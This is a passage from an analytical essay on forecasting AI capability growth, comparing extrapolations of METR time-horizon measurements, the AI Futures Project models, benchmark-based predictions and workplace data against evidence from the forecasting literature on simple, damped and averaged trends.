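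Readers mostly judged *AI 2027* by another curve, a graph on its website that showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. Lifland confirmed that the graph hadn't come from the model and was meant only to give a rough impression. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, one reader called this strong evidence against the forecast, because a nearly tenfold rise by December seemed implausible. That rise didn't happen by December, but Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours, so the graph was only a few months early.

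By late 2026 the curve predicted an 80% horizon of months. The best measured 50% horizon was about a week, and 80% horizons are always shorter. The curve had looked badly wrong in August 2025 and nearly right in April 2026, and by November it looked badly wrong again.

The choice of success rate can mislead in a similar way. In February 2026, readers noticed that Opus 4.6 was above the earlier straight-line trend at 50% success but still on it at 80%, and some saw a slowdown at 80%. Two months later, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 12 times the 20 minutes that METR had measured for o3 a year before, which works out to one doubling every 3.3 months. METR had changed its tasks in between, but a forecast that used a separate, slower trend for 80% success would have been too low within two months.

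### The AI Futures model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* model. In the new model, the time horizon depends on effective compute instead of the date, and each doubling can require more or less extra effective compute than the last. The new model also assumes smaller gains from AI assistance before AI can fully automate coding, which made the forecast date for full automation several years later.

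The forecast still depends heavily on the parameter that sets how the difficulty of each doubling changes, although that parameter is now uncertain. Kwa notes that changing it can move the arrival of the first "automated coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that forecasters have little data to estimate it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) came to list this among the method's huge weaknesses, along with the fact that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They began to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers instead.

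In a discussion of the model, one participant objected that a straight line against time would predict better than a fit against effective compute until investment collapsed or AI greatly accelerated research. The participant cited semiconductors, where progress tracked time slightly more closely than it tracked cumulative investment. But that comparison measured fit to past data rather than forecast accuracy, and it ended in 2010. Another participant expected cumulative investment to fit better after 2010, when investment slowed.

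*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The forecasts therefore changed partly because of new data on the trend and partly because of a new judgement about what an automated coder would need.

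METR's November study of Anthropic was a harder test of the model. From it, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times. Their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The elaborate model had underestimated the speed-up, after critics had attacked its predecessor for being too fast. METR's estimate is very uncertain, so the miss may be smaller than it appears. Human judgement did no better, since thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

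Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which would let a company dispense with its human researchers, in 2027. They reached the date in several ways:

| Method | Median date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
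| Other simple extrapolations | late 2027 to mid-2028 |

The full model's date also moves later if the simulations must match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. The full model and the simple extrapolations differ enough that results from 2027 should test which is more accurate.

### Predicting Opus 4.6 from other benchmarks

Forecasters can also predict a model's horizon from its scores on other benchmarks. In February 2026, before METR published its result for Opus 4.6, one forecaster added four recent benchmarks to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and re-estimated each model's capability from ten benchmarks. He then fitted the logarithm of METR's horizon to capability, using eight models released since o3 and giving more weight to the stronger ones.

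The fit matched GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 very closely, but both were among the eight models used to make it. For Opus 4.6, it gave a horizon far above 7.9 hours, the average guess among his social media followers, mainly because of one very high score on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. He distrusted the result, partly because developers tend to publish the scores that make their models look good, and guessed 8.7 hours.

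Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many benchmarks. Including those scores lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of a programming benchmark, so GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the longest predicted horizon, at 11 hours.

METR's measurements reversed this order. Its current figures are 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.3-Codex came in below GPT-5.2. The prediction for Gemini was 0.8 doublings too high. METR's intervals are too wide for any of these errors to be decisive, but the instability counts against the method whatever the true values are, because adding one model shouldn't reverse the ranking of two others.

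A plain trend was just as accurate and took much less work. Extending Opus 4.5's revised horizon of 320 minutes at one doubling every 4.3 months gives 7.8 hours for Opus 4.6, which is almost exactly the average guess of the forecaster's followers.

### Does real work show slower growth?

Naam objects that AI does far worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than on benchmarks. His objection applies to every curve so far, plain or corrected. At 80% success, he finds the original *AI 2027* curve more than 100 times too high. Part of the gap was predictable, because METR's times come from people new to the code, and people who know it well may be up to ten times faster. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields with very different time horizons, so a much shorter horizon on real work doesn't by itself imply slower growth.

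Naam's stronger claim is that the horizon in real work is growing more slowly than forecast. Google published figures for only one period, so the evidence comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing a logistic curve like METR's through the two points for each month, at the middle of each range on a log scale, gives these horizons:

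| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October 80% horizon matches Naam's adjusted estimate of 16 minutes, and it did grow slowly. But the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's trend. The growth rates differ because success rose more on the longer tasks, which made the curve of success against task length shallower and held down the 80% horizon.

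Two points can't establish how steep a curve is. If the March and October curves were equally steep, both horizons would have doubled about every 3.5 months. The 80% figures also rely on extrapolating to tasks much shorter than those in either range. Naam's comparison at 80% may be right because he used OpenAI's fuller monthly data, but it covers only June to October.

Measured growth may also be too low because the tasks changed during the year. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work. Success rates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. In the September data, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

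METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. AI models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR has no earlier results on these tasks, so the new results show a weakness but not a trend. The workplace data are a good reason not to read benchmark horizons as forecasts of automation, but they don't yet show that the plain trend gave the wrong pace.

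### Evidence from other fields

Other fields offer many more tests. In the M competitions, which the statistician Spyros Makridakis began in 1982, forecasters predict withheld values from large collections of real series. The third, described in Makridakis and Michèle Hibon's *The M3-Competition* (2000), compared 24 methods on 3,003 series. Some yearly series had as few as 14 observations, and the methods had to forecast them six years ahead, so they are roughly comparable to the AI record. Makridakis and Hibon concluded that complex statistical methods don't necessarily forecast better than simple ones.

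Later competitions qualified this finding. A hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network won the fourth competition, which covered 100,000 series, although the purely machine-learning entries did poorly. Machine-learning methods won the fifth, which covered more than 40,000 series of Walmart sales. The winning methods learned patterns from thousands of related series and applied them to each one. Forecasters of AI progress have only a few related series, so they can't estimate a complicated curve that way.

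In *Simple versus complex forecasting* (2015), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reviewed 32 papers that compared simple and complex forecasting methods. None found, on balance, that complexity improved accuracy, and in the 25 papers that measured the difference, complexity raised errors by 27% on average. Green and Armstrong counted a method as simple if its users could understand it. METR's seven-month and four-month trends are both simple by that standard, so the finding is no reason to prefer one over the other. It is more relevant to the AI Futures models.

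The correction with the best general record is a damped trend, which Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie introduced in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985). It assumes that growth fades:

forecast h steps ahead = current level + slope × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

The forecast is a straight line when φ = 1 and flattens when φ is smaller. Damping tends to help with business and economic series, whose trends often fade, but it would have made the forecast less accurate here. If the four-month trend had lost a tenth of its slope each quarter, it would have predicted 3.5 doublings between February 2025 and November 2026. The undamped trend predicted 5.2, and the record rose by 5.6.

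Technology is a closer comparison than sales. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied the costs of 66 technologies, from solar panels to chemicals. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year brings the average change plus a shock, and the effects of the shocks persist. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation K, and the forecaster estimates the drift from m years of data, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is

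K² × (τ + τ²/m)

In Farmer and Lafond's formula, which treats progress as a random walk with drift, forecast errors come from future shocks and from error in the estimated drift. Ordinary regression assumes a fixed trend, under which the error from future shocks doesn't grow with time, so its intervals are too narrow if progress is really a random walk. Farmer and Lafond tested their formula by making forecasts from past data. It described the errors well once they allowed for correlation between shocks in neighbouring years, which widens the errors further.

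If METR's horizons have yearly shocks of one doubling, a forecaster in early 2025 with six years of data would have had a standard error of 1.5 doublings for November 2026. The seven-month trend's miss of 2.6 doublings would then be 1.7 standard errors, which is unlucky but not extraordinary. On this assumption, METR's central forecast was reasonable, but its interval was far too narrow.

### Few independent tests, and the case for averaging

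The errors for the five models overlap, so they count as fewer than five independent tests. The faster growth that made the seven-month trend too low for Opus 4.6 also made it too low for every later model. The period from March 2025 to November 2026 is long enough for only one year-long forecast, or three six-month forecasts that don't overlap. If two methods are equally good, there is a one in four chance that one of them will win all three six-month tests. Bringing that chance below 5% would take six wins out of six, which requires three years of data.

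The record is therefore only weak evidence that the four-month trend is a better general method than the seven-month trend, even though the difference in error was large. It provides almost no evidence for choosing between the four-month trend and the *AI 2027* rule.

A forecaster who didn't know which curve to trust could have averaged them. Averages did well in the M competitions, and 12 of the 17 most accurate methods in the fourth were combinations. Three curves were available by April 2025, and their typical errors across the five models are:

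| Forecast | Typical error, in doublings |
|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling | 2.0 |
| Four-month doubling | 0.7 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 0.7 |
| Equal average of the three, on a log scale | 1.1 |

The average of the three curves was much more accurate than METR's headline trend but less accurate than either faster curve. Averaging works best when some forecasts are too high and others too low, but all three curves were too low for the first four models. Adding Ge and colleagues' later S-curve would have lowered the average further.

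Averaging the three curves would have helped more with estimating the uncertainty. Their average forecast for November 2026 is 22 hours, and the spread between them alone implies a standard error of 1.3 doublings, or a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. The measured 40 hours is well within that range.
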